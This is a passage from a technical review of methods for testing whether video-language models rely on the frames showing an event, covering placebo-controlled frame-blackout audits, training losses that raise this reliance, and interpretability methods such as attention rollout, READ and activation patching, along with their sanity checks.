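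The audit scores the annotated answer three times:

1. With the original video x, it computes ℓ(x), the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer.
2. It blacks out the frames inside the annotated interval and scores the same answer on this video, x_E.
3. It blacks out equally many frames, drawn at random from outside the interval, and scores the answer on this video, x_O. It averages the result over three draws.

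The two drops and their difference are

d_E = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x_E)

d_O = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x_O)

ψ = d_E − d_O

The unit is the nat, which is based on the natural logarithm. A drop of 0.2 nats per token lowers the typical token's probability by about 18%, and a drop of 1.8 cuts it to about a sixth. The score on the original video cancels out of ψ, so a model doesn't get a higher ψ just by becoming more confident about intact videos.

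Jin and colleagues mainly wanted to know what further training does to a model. They therefore compared each trained model with the base model it came from:

Γ = average of (ψ of the trained model − ψ of the base model)

The average covers only the questions both models answer correctly on the original video. Before further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a ψ of about 0.2 on the questions it got right. A Γ of zero means training left ψ unchanged on average, not that the model ignores the event.

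Most earlier audits let the model answer again after the edit. If the new interval differs from the old one, the model may have lost its evidence, or it may have made a different guess. Scoring a fixed answer avoids this ambiguity and also detects losses of confidence too small to change the answer. The drawback is that two of the models, TimeZero and Time-R1, normally write out their reasoning before answering, and the audit scores their answers without it.

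To set a threshold for Γ, Jin and colleagues compared training runs that used the same recipe but different random seeds, and so should differ only by chance. Across two pairs of runs, the 95% confidence intervals for Γ extended at most 0.23 from zero, so Γ counts as an effect only if it is farther than that from zero. When the edit replaces frames with footage from another video, the threshold is 0.31.

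An ordinary confidence interval would have been too lenient, because it accounts for the choice of test videos but not for random variation between training runs. In a later check, two seeds of the same recipe gave Γ values of +0.04 and −0.07, and both intervals excluded zero. But the limit of 0.23 may be too high to detect small real effects in other models, because the pairs that set it came from a training method that changes ψ far more than the others do.

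### Higher accuracy without more dependence

Jin and colleagues audited six models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained three themselves. One learned from 2,400 annotated intervals by supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the correct answer in each example. Another learned by reinforcement learning with IoU as the reward, and the third learned to prefer answers given with an intact video over those given with a corrupted one. The other three, TimeZero, Time-R1 and VideoChat-R1, are public models that other groups trained with IoU rewards.

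Two further tests use the answers that the models generate. The first is the evidence share:

evidence share = 1 − a_E / a_O

Here a_E is the accuracy with the event's frames black, and a_O is the accuracy with equally many other frames black. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a_E was 17.0% and a_O was 54.3%, so its evidence share was 69%. Its a_O was higher than its 48.9% accuracy on the same videos intact, perhaps because blacking out other footage leaves fewer places where the event could be.

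The second test, the moved-event test, swaps the event's frames with an equally long block elsewhere in the video and counts how often the model's predicted interval moves with the event.

The table gives each model's change from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points except for Γ. The last column gives the share of videos for which the model still named an interval when every frame was black. Accuracy comes from the 3,720 test questions of Charades-STA, a benchmark of everyday activities filmed at home.

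| Model | Accuracy | Γ | Evidence share | Follows moved event | Answers all-black videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +9.4 | −0.09 | −14.7 | +7.0 | 78% |
| IoU reward | +13.6 | 0.00 | −6.1 | +8.7 | 32% |
| Preference for intact video | +8.8 | −0.03 | +1.1 | +5.1 | 2.5% |
| TimeZero | +19.8 | −0.08 | +1.3 | +16.2 | 97% |
| Time-R1 | +12.2 | +0.02 | −4.4 | +15.3 | 80% |
| VideoChat-R1 | +20.1 | +0.05 | +8.2 | +20.8 | 100% |

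Accuracy rose by 9 to 20 points, but no model's Γ exceeded 0.23. The models still use the event. On questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had got wrong and the model with the IoU reward got right, the latter's answer stayed correct 88% of the time when other frames were blacked out, but only 24% of the time when the event's frames were. These newly correct answers depended on the event about as much as the old ones had.

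Part of the extra accuracy came from answering without visual evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named an interval for 12% of all-black videos, and fine-tuning raised this to 78%. Most of these answers were wrong, but some were right, as with grey images in question answering. With no visible frames, the fine-tuned model answered 14% of all the questions correctly, up from 0.7% before fine-tuning. VideoChat-R1 named an interval for 100% of the black videos, but this figure is less informative because its answer format gives it no way to decline. The preference-trained model declined almost every black video, yet its Γ was no higher than the others', so declining to answer without a picture doesn't indicate that a model depends more on the event.

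Another part came from learning one group of annotators' habits. A fixed answer of 0 to 10 seconds, which uses neither the video nor the question, scores 31.7% on Charades-STA, two thirds of what Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores. A separate project, TimeLens, re-annotated the same videos, and 870 questions appear in both versions. On these questions, the three public models beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 9 to 19 points under the original labels but did no better than it under the new ones. Interval length explains much of differences like this. A model trained on TimeLens-style labels scored 41.7% under the original labels. When Jin and colleagues changed the length of each predicted interval to 8 seconds and kept its centre, the score rose to 67.8%.

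### Frames that are enough, and frames that are needed

The public models got better at finding events. Their predictions followed a moved event 15 to 21 points more often than those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For the other three models, the change was smaller, and its confidence interval included zero. But neither the public models' evidence share nor their Γ clearly rose.

These results are consistent because the tests measure different things. If the answer moves with the event's frames, those frames are sufficient to determine it, at least while the rest of the video is present. The evidence share and ψ measure whether the frames are necessary. For example, a model might look for the event and guess "0 to 10 seconds" if it can't find it. If the event happens in the first ten seconds, the model's answer changes when the event is moved to the end, but stays correct when the event is blacked out,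 because the guess happens to be right. Training that improves the search without removing the guess raises the score on the moved-event test but not the evidence share.

The moved-event figures come from about a hundred questions per model, and their confidence intervals are wide. For example, TimeZero's gain of 16.2 points has an interval of 6 to 27.

### Training a model to depend on the event

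Because ψ comes from the model's own probabilities, training can increase it directly. Jin and colleagues wrote a loss that compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its base model. For a given version of the video,

r(x) = log p(correct answer | x) under the trained model − the same quantity under the base model

Leaving out the weights for different kinds of edit, the loss is

L = α × (−ℓ(x)) + softplus(−β[r(x) − r(x_E)]) + softplus(−β[r(x_O) − r(x_E)]) + max(0, d_O − 1.25 × d_O of the base model − 0.10)

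The softplus function, log(1 + exp(u)), is always positive and shrinks towards zero as u falls. The first term, weighted by α, is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. The second rewards a larger drop when the event's frames are missing. The third requires this drop to exceed the drop from the placebo edit, and β scales both comparisons. The last term penalises a placebo drop much larger than the base model's.

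The table shows why the placebo terms are necessary. Each row adds one term to the row above it. Drops and Γ are for black frames, in nats per token. Accuracy is the change in points from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Terms in the loss | Event drop d_E | Placebo drop d_O | Γ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.09 | +9.4 |
| Reward for the event drop | 2.44 | 1.65 | +0.54 | +6.7 |
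| Comparison with the placebo | 2.80 | 0.49 | +2.05 | −3.8 |
| Limit on the placebo drop | 1.82 | 0.01 | +1.63 | +4.4 |

Rewarding only the event drop taught the model to lose confidence wherever the video had been edited. Its placebo drop was two thirds as large as its event drop. In a removal test without a placebo, this model would have seemed more dependent on the event than the final model, because its event drop was 2.44 and the final model's was 1.82. Its Γ of +0.54 also passes the limit of 0.23, so only the high placebo drop reveals the problem. Jin and colleagues therefore report the placebo drop of every trained model beside its Γ.

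Training with all the terms raised Γ in all five base models, and the placebo drops stayed close to those of the base models. The effect on accuracy depended on α. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raising α from 0.25 to 1 lowered Γ from 2.03 to 1.03 and raised the accuracy gain from 2.1 to 6.7 points, still less than the 9.4 points from plain fine-tuning. VideoChat-R1, which was already accurate, lost 2.7 points at α = 0.5.

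The trade-off nearly disappears when the loss is combined with the IoU reward. When Jin and colleagues added their loss with a small weight, accuracy rose by 15.3 points for one seed and 15.9 for another, about the same as with the IoU reward alone. Γ rose to about 0.9. On QVHighlights, a second dataset that none of these models were trained on, the combined method gained 11.2 points and the IoU reward alone gained 12.2.

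### How the trained models react to a missing event

The training also changed the answers the models generate. With α = 0.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 52.3% of videos when they were intact, 55.8% when other frames were black and 8.7% when the event's frames were black. Its evidence share was therefore 84%, up from 69% before training.

Many of the lost answers became refusals, and the likelihoods show the same pattern. Most of this model's Γ came from the tags around the answer and the first token after the opening tag, where the model either starts a time or declines. The times themselves contributed only 0.07. So the model had mostly learned to judge whether to answer. That may be useful, but someone told that its chosen times depend on the event would expect more. When Jin and colleagues forced every model to name an interval, blacking out the event still lowered this one's score by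 15 points more than the placebo did, relative to the base model, compared with 5 points for plain fine-tuning. In another version, they applied the two comparison terms only to the times, which moved the dependence to the times without reducing the accuracy gain.

Γ also depends on the wording of the instruction. Under one rewording, it was 1.24 for one seed of the trained model and 0.45 for another, a gap much larger than 0.23. Under an answer format with fixed tags, it fell to 0.10 and 0.20. The limit of 0.23 therefore applies only to the prompt used in training. Γ was steadier for the models that combined the new loss with the IoU reward. It stayed between 0.81 and 0.92 under both rewordings, but fell to 0.31 under the tagged format.

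A model could also get a high Γ by reacting to damage at the times named in the answer, whatever those frames show. To test this, Jin and colleagues used videos with two annotated events, A and B. They kept scoring A's interval but changed the question to one about B. A model that only detects damage at the named times should still lose more from blacking out A, while one that uses the question should now lose more from blacking out B.

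After training, the effect reversed in this way in ten of eleven models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TimeZero and Time-R1. In the models based on VideoChat-R1, it shrank by half to two thirds but didn't reverse, so these models still respond partly to the position of the edit rather than to the question.

### Limits of the audit

The audit treats the frames inside the annotated interval as the evidence, so its results depend on the annotators' choices. Small errors in the interval seem tolerable. Moving the edges of the blacked-out stretch by 10% of the event's length gave a Γ between 1.10 and 1.74, compared with 1.62 for the annotated edges. The results also had the same direction with the TimeLens labels. But the audit treats a clue outside the interval, such as someone walking towards the door with a screwdriver, as placebo material, so a model that sensibly uses it would get a lower ψ.

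The placebo frames are usually scattered through the video, while the event is one continuous stretch, so the two edits differ in the arrangement of the frames as well as their content. Jin and colleagues repeated the audit with consecutive placebo frames. Among the models they tested, Γ was between 1.33 and 1.65 for those trained with the new loss and between −0.07 and +0.03 for the others.

The likelihood samples are small. The main audit uses 200 questions from 79 videos but counts only those that both models answer correctly, which leaves between 55 and 143. A repeat on 600 questions from other videos gave similar values, −0.07 for plain fine-tuning and +1.50 for the new loss. Nearly all the results come from one task, although a brief test on slide presentations showed the same pattern. Blacking out the pages with the evidence lowered two models' log-likelihood by 2.00 and 2.61 nats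 per token, while blacking out the same number of other pages lowered it by 0.00 and 0.06.

A larger gap is that the audit can't identify which feature inside the frames a model uses. A black frame removes the box, the hand, the lighting and everything else at once. If the studio's logo had been in frames 4 and 5 of the ten-frame clip, a model that uses the logo and one that uses the box would both have a ψ of 2. In one variation, Jin and colleagues covered only the middle of each event frame with a grey patch, and Γ fell from 1.62 to 0.60. This suggests that the model also uses the edges of the picture, or can use them when the middle is covered, but the test doesn't separate the object from its surroundings.

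It is also unclear whether more dependence makes a model more reliable. On test questions where events happen at different points in the video than in training, the model trained with the new loss kept 35% of its accuracy gain, and the fine-tuned model kept 36%. Among all the models compared, those with a higher Γ did not consistently keep more of their gain.

### Matched controls in other studies

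A control inside the picture would come closer to isolating a feature. *Evidence-RL* (2026) applies one to still images, as a training reward. It erases a region that may contain the evidence by replacing the region's vectors with the average of their neighbours, and measures how much the log-probability of the model's answer drops. It then does the same to regions of equal area elsewhere in the image. The score is

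m = tanh((drop for the evidence region − average drop for the other regions) / (standard deviation of those other drops + a small constant))

Training gives correct answers a higher reward when m is larger. The average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on nine benchmarks rose from 61.2% to 67.1%, but the audit of video models shows that a gain in accuracy doesn't prove the model relies more on the evidence. The regions come from boxes that people drew around objects, and *Evidence-RL* acknowledges that a box may not contain the evidence for a particular question.

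A system that gives varying answers to the same input needs a different control. In *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) studied a video agent, which searches a video with software tools, turns the frames it finds into text and answers from that text. They scrambled the visual structure of the retrieved frames and ran the last stages again. As a control, which they call a sham, they reran the same stages on the intact frames. Over 1,258 questions, the answer changed in 64% of runs with scrambled frames and in 35% of runs with intact ones, so the lost evidence can't account for all of the 64%.

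The placebo edit changes no frames, so it corrects for random variation but not for a system that does worse when any frame is scrambled. Correcting for that would require a third set of runs, with frames scrambled outside the evidence.

The sham comparison is also much more reliable as an average than for a single question. If δ_d and δ_s are a question's rates of change with scrambled and intact frames, and each condition has k runs, the variance of the measured difference is

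(δ_d(1 − δ_d) + δ_s(1 − δ_s)) / k

For a question with the average rates and three runs per condition, the standard deviation is about 0.39, which is larger than the average effect of 0.29. With three runs, 372 questions showed no difference. After ten runs, 180 of these showed a positive difference, 70 a negative one and 122 still none. AlHamidi and colleagues advise against using the score as proof that an answer is based on the right footage, because the score was only weakly related to how much of the annotated evidence the agent had retrieved.

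Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness*, used a looser control on eight older models. They measured how many of the claims in a model's written reasoning an automatic checker could confirm in the video. They then divided the drop in this figure after relevant edits by the drop after irrelevant ones, adjusting for the size of the edits. For Video-LLaVA, moving important objects lowered the figure by 18.9 points and irrelevant edits lowered it by 4.2. For CLIP-ViL, the smallest model, the drops were 12.7 and 8.1, so much of its apparent sensitivity to the objects may be sensitivity to edits in general. The ratio becomes unstable when irrelevant edits have almost no effect, and they cap it at 10. The measure is also based on what a model writes about the video, which may differ from what its answer depends on.

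These studies support using a control, but none of them repeats the audit by Jin and colleagues. The same team ran the 600-question check and the extra training seeds, and no independent replication appears to have been published. The team has released its code, question lists and nine of the trained models, so another group could rerun the main comparisons without training anything.

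## Tracing contributions inside the network, and checking the tracing methods

Removing frames can show that an answer depends on frames 4 and 5, but not how their content reaches the answer. Two families of methods look for that route inside the network. Decomposition methods split the output, or an intermediate signal, into a share for each observation. Intervention methods change an internal signal and measure how the output changes.

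A decomposition calculates a frame's share of the output while holding part of the computation fixed, such as the attention weights. Changing the frame would change that part too, so the share counts as evidence of reliance only if changing the frame would change the output by roughly the predicted amount. An intervention does change the output, but interpreting that change requires assuming that the altered signal carries the information in question and little else, that the information has no other route to the answer, and that the model responds to the altered signal as it would to an ordinary one.

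### Dividing the output among the frames

Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout for transformers in 2020. It follows the attention weights through all the layers instead of displaying those of one layer. Each layer adds a weighted average of vectors to a position's own vector, and rollout counts the two parts equally:

Bₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

rollout = B_L × … × B₂ × B₁

Aₗ is the table of attention weights in layer l, and I is a table in which every position keeps only its own vector. Suppose that in the first of two layers, frame 4 attends to frame 1 with weight 0.6 and to itself with weight 0.4, while the position that produces the answer attends only to itself. In the second layer, the answer position attends only to frame 4. Frame 1's share of the answer is then 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and frame 4's is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Frame 1 gets credit although the answer position never attends to it directly.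 But rollout uses only the attention weights, so it leaves out the strength and sign of each contribution.

Gradient-based scores take the content into account by multiplying each number in a frame's vectors by the rate at which the output changes with it. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Adaptation*, used such a score while restoring some of the temporal reasoning that language models lose when developers adapt them to video:

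score of frame t = Σ |v × ∂s/∂v|, over all numbers v in the frame's vectors

Here, s is the model's score for its chosen option minus its score for the strongest alternative. In one example, the original model's frame scores were highest for a phone call, while the repaired model's were highest for two separate events that explained a death. The absolute values don't distinguish frames that support the answer from frames that oppose it, and a few examples aren't enough to establish how often the top-scoring frames are the ones the model relies on.

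Gradients also fail when the input contains more evidence than the model needs. Suppose the model that accepts either cue outputs the smaller of 1 and (box + logo). When both cues equal 1, a tiny change in either leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. On this path, the output rises until both cues reach 0.5 and then stays at 1, so each cue gets a score of 0.5.

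Relevance propagation, which Hense and colleagues applied to tissue slides, works back from the output score. At each unit it divides the relevance in proportion to what the inputs contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × (contribution of i to j) / (sum of all contributions to j)

If a unit has a relevance of 2 and received 3 from frame 1 and 1 from frame 4, frame 1 gets 1.5 and frame 4 gets 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, but this doesn't guarantee that the shares are correct, because the rules for attention, gates and other nonlinear steps are design choices.

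### READ: unrolling the state of a video model

A transformer's attention weights list the interactions between tokens, but a state-space model such as VideoMamba has no such list. As it goes through a clip patch by patch, it keeps a running summary called the state. In simplified form,

hₛ = aₛhₛ₋₁ + xₛ

where xₛ is what step s adds and aₛ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old state that survives. The network computes both from the input.

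Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, unroll this formula at the position whose state the classifier reads. With three steps,

h₃ = a₃a₂x₁ + a₃x₂ + x₃

If the steps add 2, 1 and 3 and half the state survives each time, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 4. Each term is one step's share of the result, and the shares of a frame's patches add up to the frame's share. These shares are exact for the values of a that the network computed for this clip. Deleting a frame would change some of those values, so deleting one with a share of 0.5 wouldn't necessarily lower the state by exactly 0.5.

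READ only estimates the frame's share of the class score. VideoMamba has 24 or 32 blocks, depending on its size, and each has its own state. READ measures how far each patch's share in a block points towards the class, then adds up the results over the blocks. It treats each block's output as if it passed through the later blocks unchanged, although those blocks transform it.

The choice of direction matters because the classifier first rescales its input vector to a standard length. A contribution that only lengthens the vector leaves the score unchanged, and READ gives it no credit. A typical block moves the vector by 24% of its length, and the first block moves it by 97%. A gradient at a single point would therefore be inaccurate, so READ averages the gradient over each block's whole movement.

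A small filter mixes neighbouring patches before they enter the state, so READ then reassigns the contributions to the patches they came from. It also keeps only the 96 most heavily weighted channels in each block and lowers the score of patches on which the blocks disagree. These last two steps discard part of the decomposition, so the shares in the final map no longer add up to the whole.

READ also inherits the problem of mixed frames. If an early block has copied the logo from frame 1 into frame 4's vectors and a later block reads it there, READ attributes the logo's contribution to frame 4 instead of frame 1.

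### The pull of the first frame

VideoMamba scans each clip in both directions. The classifier reads a special token that the backward scan reaches last, just after the patches of the first frame. The contributions of those patches have barely faded by then, so a method that adds up the size of contributions will favour the first frame whatever it shows.

READ's scores have signs, so contributions for and against the class can cancel, which reduces the effect. To reduce it further, Trędowicz and colleagues repeat the unrolling without the patches' content or signs, to measure how much could have arrived from each position. They then compute

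frame score = average share of the frame's patches / √(average amount that could have arrived)

The table gives results for VideoMamba-S, the middle of three sizes, on three datasets. Something-Something contains hand movements that are usually impossible to identify from one frame, Kinetics-400 contains human actions, and COIN contains instructional videos. Faithfulness is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve when whole frames are added or removed in ranked order. The centre control always highlights the middle of the picture. For the random control, the last three columns give the rate expected by chance.

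| Method | Faithfulness, Something-Something | Kinetics-400 | COIN | First frame ranked highest, Something-Something | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 | 6.2% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| Centre | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.003 | – | – | – |
| Layer-CAM (activations and gradients) | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 89.3% | 86.7% | 71.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 10.7% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
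| MambaLRP (relevance propagation) | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 35.7% | 67.0% | 12.7% |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 6.7% | 28.0% | 3.7% |

READ scores far above both controls, so its ranking reflects what affects the classifier. It does not consistently beat MambaLRP, however. READ does better on Kinetics-400 and COIN with the small and medium models but worse with the tiny one, and MambaLRP does better on Something-Something at all three sizes. MambaLRP is also better at ranking patches within frames, scoring 0.451 to 0.564 in this model against 0.364 to 0.467 for READ. READ's clearest advantage is that it needs less memory. On the largest model, its low-memory version takes about as long as a fast version of MambaLRP but needs 0.06 GB beyond ordinary classification, compared with 7.01 GB for MambaLRP.

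Trędowicz and colleagues treat the preference for the first frame as an error in the other methods. Some of the preference may be real, because the first frame may influence the answer most if it fades least. On Something-Something, MambaLRP ranks the first frame highest five times as often as READ does, yet it is more faithful than READ. Removing READ's adjustments raises its score there from 0.154 to 0.174, although the position correction is only one of them. Blacking out the first frame in many clips, and comparing the effect with that of blacking out a random frame, would show how much of the preference comes from the model.

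On COIN, READ's top frame fell within the annotated step in 53% to 59% of clips, compared with 44% to 52% for random scores, though this is evidence only of plausibility.

### Blocking attention and replacing activations

A tester can block attention between two positions by adding minus infinity to the attention score before the softmax. The weight becomes exactly zero, and the remaining weights grow to keep the sum at 1. Unlike replacing a frame with a black one, this leaves the video intact and cuts a single route for information in chosen layers. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) separates three such routes: from the video to the words, between frames, and within a frame.

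Replacing activations, usually called activation patching, takes two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the ten-frame clip with the open box visible and the same clip with the box covered. The tester runs the model on both and stores the activations, which are the vectors inside the network. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) gives the usual measure, here applied to the clip:

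effect = M(covered clip, with an activation from the visible clip) − M(covered clip)

M can be the model's confidence in "opens a box". Suppose M is 0.9 for the visible clip and 0.1 for the covered one, and rises to 0.7 for the covered clip when we insert frame 4's vectors from the visible clip at layer 10. The effect is 0.6, three quarters of the full difference of 0.8, so those vectors are nearly sufficient to restore the answer. Replacing them in the visible clip with the covered clip's vectors would test whether they are necessary.

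Replacing too few positions can hide a dependence. Replacing a single position locates factual knowledge well in text models, but *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that it fails in image-language models because visual information is spread over the whole sequence. Replacing all the image tokens recovered 70% of the full effect in Qwen2-VL and at least 97% in the LLaVA family and DeepSeek-Janus. Replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2% of the answers.

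Trędowicz and colleagues used replacement to check an assumption behind READ. They ran the model on one clip, B, while holding parts of the network at the values produced by another clip, A. With A's gates, which scale each channel of a block's output, the model gave A's class for 88% of 40 pairs from Something-Something and 92% of 40 pairs from Kinetics-400. With A's settings for the state update instead, it gave A's class for at most 2%. As a control, they replaced all these values with ones from the same clip, and the output stayed the same.

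They take this as support for READ, which multiplies each share by the gate's actual value and so includes the decisive part. But the result also suggests a gap in READ. Because it treats the gates as fixed, it doesn't count any effect a frame has on the answer by changing the gates in later blocks.

### How frame order reaches the answer

In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2026) traced how video-language models process frame order. Their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, received eight frames and merged them into four. The questions came from TempCompass, a benchmark about direction, speed, order and other changes over time. They measured how much each intervention changed the probability of the correct answer.

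Such a model could get the order from the position number attached to each token. It could also use the order in which tokens arrive, because Qwen2.5-VL uses causal attention, where each token can attend only to earlier ones. Reversing the frames' position numbers lowered the probability by only 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points across four types of question. When Shi and colleagues reversed the frames but kept each frame's original number, the probability fell by 8.2 to 15.5 points.

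They then blocked attention in five layers at a time. Cutting the connections between frames did the most damage around layer 10, and cutting those from the frames to the question did the most around layer 15. At the final position, which produces the answer, blocking the question's tokens lowered the probability by more than 40 points in two of the four tasks, while blocking the video's tokens had almost no effect. Removing all the video tokens from layers 20 to 28 changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

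This model's answer therefore depends on the video, but hardly at all through direct attention from the final position to the frames, so a heatmap of that attention would misrepresent how information from the video reaches the answer.

Shi and colleagues conclude that information about time collects in the last frame. When the question's tokens could attend to only one frame, accuracy usually fell by less than 2 points if that frame was the last, but by more than 8 points on multiple-choice questions if it was the first. A bright last frame on a heatmap might therefore reflect content from earlier frames. But the last frame alone isn't enough. When the question could attend only to the last frame in layers 10 to 20, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.1% on the multiple-choice questions and from 75.1% to 71.9% on another benchmark, NExT-QA.

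*Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) found a similar route in several other models. Information passes between frames, then to the question and its answer options, and finally to the position that produces the answer. When attention between frames was blocked in the first half of the layers of a video-trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B, accuracy on questions the model had previously answered correctly fell by 18% to 61%, depending on the task. In one example, the model had described a person standing up, but with attention blocked it described the person sitting down.

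Kim and colleagues also tested whether this route is sufficient. When they kept only its connections, 42% of the total, the model's accuracy on the TVBench benchmark was 51.2%, compared with 51.5% for the complete model and 40.1% when they kept an equal number of connections at random. They had chosen the layers by studying tasks from TVBench, but the result was similar on TOMATO, a separate benchmark, with 29.2% for the route alone, 30.2% for the complete model and 23.1% for the random connections. Random blocking serves as a control here, although scattered cuts might disturb a model more than cutting whole stages does.

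*CircuitProbe* (2025) uses attention blocking to cross-check a related account, in which general context enters the answer in the early and middle layers and object details enter later.

Causal attention doesn't explain every model's sensitivity to frame order. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, tested Molmo2, in which video tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Rahman reversed the frames and either gave them new position numbers in the order shown or let them keep their original ones, as Shi and colleagues had done. Rahman then scored each answer against both possible directions to determine whether the model had followed the order in which the frames were shown or their position numbers. The table gives the results for 232 questions about which way an object moves, where guessing would score 25%.

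| Model | Numbers match the reversed frames: reversed direction | Original numbers: reversed direction | Original numbers: original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 60% | 8% | 67% |

Both models can answer correctly about a video that runs backwards. When the position numbers conflict with the frames, Qwen3-VL mostly follows the frames, while Molmo2 reports a movement it was never shown. This difference doesn't show up in ordinary scores, since both model families gain about 20 points on TempCompass when given the full video instead of a single frame. A selector that passes on frames with misleading position numbers could therefore harm Molmo2 far more than Qwen3-VL. Rahman warns that the conflict is artificial and doesn't show how often either model fails on ordinary videos.

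Activation replacement could not have settled this, because an intervention can only test information that the replaced signal contains. The two versions contain the same frames, and the position numbers enter the calculation inside each attention layer, so the activations that pass between layers don't store those numbers.

### Backup routes and unnatural activations

Blocking one route to the answer may have no effect if the information can take another. Kim and colleagues found that when they blocked too few layers, information got past through residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so they blocked nine layers at a time.

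In another example, from Rahman's experiments, shuffling the frames made the models less accurate. Replacing the activations entering the first layer with those from an unshuffled run restored all the lost accuracy in every model except Qwen3-VL. That model adds features from its image encoder again inside the first three layers, which reintroduced the shuffled features. Replacing the activations in all three layers restored the rest of its accuracy. A tester who had stopped after the first layer might have concluded that the order of the input frames explained only part of the loss.

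An unused route can cause the opposite error, where the tester finds an effect that doesn't come through the route the model normally uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which a replacement changed the output by activating a parallel path that had been inactive. Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice.

Replacement can also produce activations that the model would never produce by itself. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and all natural activations lie within 1 of zero, as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) do. Replacing the first number of the second point with that of the first gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from zero even though each number is normal on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that in a simple setting of this kind, replacing enough coordinates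 is certain to produce such points. It also reports that unnatural activations are common in practice. The problem is similar to that of the black frame, but nobody can see it by looking at the video.

A control position helps test whether an intervention's effect comes from general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied where a language model, Gemma 3, stores the confidence it expresses in its answers. The researchers measured how far their interventions moved the activations at the position of interest and at the next position, and compared both shifts with natural variation across 3,000 trials. The shifts were about the same size, but their effects on the expressed confidence differed greatly. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, though still a possible one, because a shift of the same size could be more disruptive at one position than at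 the other.

### Maps that ignore the model

Tracing methods also need testing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. A map that explains what the network learned should change a lot. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method known for sharp pictures, produced maps that barely changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. These maps mostly traced the edges in the image.

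In a second check, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training examples. Such a network has learned nothing general about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

These checks can reveal a bad method, but a method that passes them may still be unfaithful. Trędowicz and colleagues randomised all the weights of VideoMamba-S and compared the resulting maps for Something-Something clips with the originals. The correlation was 0.06 for READ and Layer-CAM, 0.05 for MambaLRP and 0.01 for integrated gradients, so all four methods passed easily. Yet Layer-CAM was much less faithful than READ and ranked the first frame highest in 89% of the clips.

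A stricter version keeps the weights and changes the class the map is meant to explain. The maps for the predicted class and the runner-up had a correlation of 0.70 for MambaLRP, 0.71 for Layer-CAM, 0.45 for READ and 0.32 for integrated gradients. The right value is hard to determine, because two similar actions may depend on the same frames.

Trędowicz and colleagues also ran the methods on 40 clips of pure noise. Noise contains no event, so any steady trend in scores from the first frame to the last must come from the method or the network. With the Something-Something model, the correlation between a frame's score and its place in the clip was −0.72 for MambaLRP, meaning earlier frames scored higher, compared with 0.07 for READ and 0.04 for random scores. With the Kinetics-400 model, READ's correlation was −0.29, so some of the preference for early frames remained. But such a trend could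 also arise because the network really does weigh early frames more heavily.

### Cues that the model has to use

None of these checks compares results with a known right answer. One way to create such an answer is to plant a cue in the data and set the labels so that a model can succeed only by using that cue. Pruthi and colleagues used the same logic when they labelled biographies by their pronouns alone.

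In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail and colleagues built such data for time series. Each example contained many measurements over many time steps, and the class depended on whether the values in one block were raised or lowered. Many common methods failed to locate the block reliably in recurrent, convolutional and transformer models, largely because they didn't separate the importance of a time step from that of a measurement. Scoring the time steps first, and then the measurements within the important ones, improved the results.

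Zhou and colleagues adapted the idea to natural images and text in 2022, in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They reassigned labels to weaken their link to the original content, then added a feature that matched the new labels. High accuracy on fresh examples then proves that the model uses the added feature. They found deficiencies in saliency maps, attention and selected rationales even under these conditions.

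*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* extends the same approach to interventions. It constructs cases where we know whether an unnatural activation makes an intervention misleading, and uses these known answers to score methods for detecting misleading interventions.

### A planted logo

To apply a planted cue to the ten-frame clips, we could relabel each clip by coin toss and then put the logo in frame 1 of every "yes" clip. The box opening would no longer predict the label, so a model that ignores the logo could get only about 50% of new clips right. If a model trained on these clips gets 98% right, it can be guessing on at most about 4% of them, because guesses are wrong half the time. It must use the logo on nearly all the rest.

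A good tracing method should then rank frame 1 highest in the "yes" clips. In the "no" clips, the model relies on the logo's absence, so there is nothing to highlight, as with the missing marker in Raff and Holt's tests. The tester should leave those clips out or give them a different logo.

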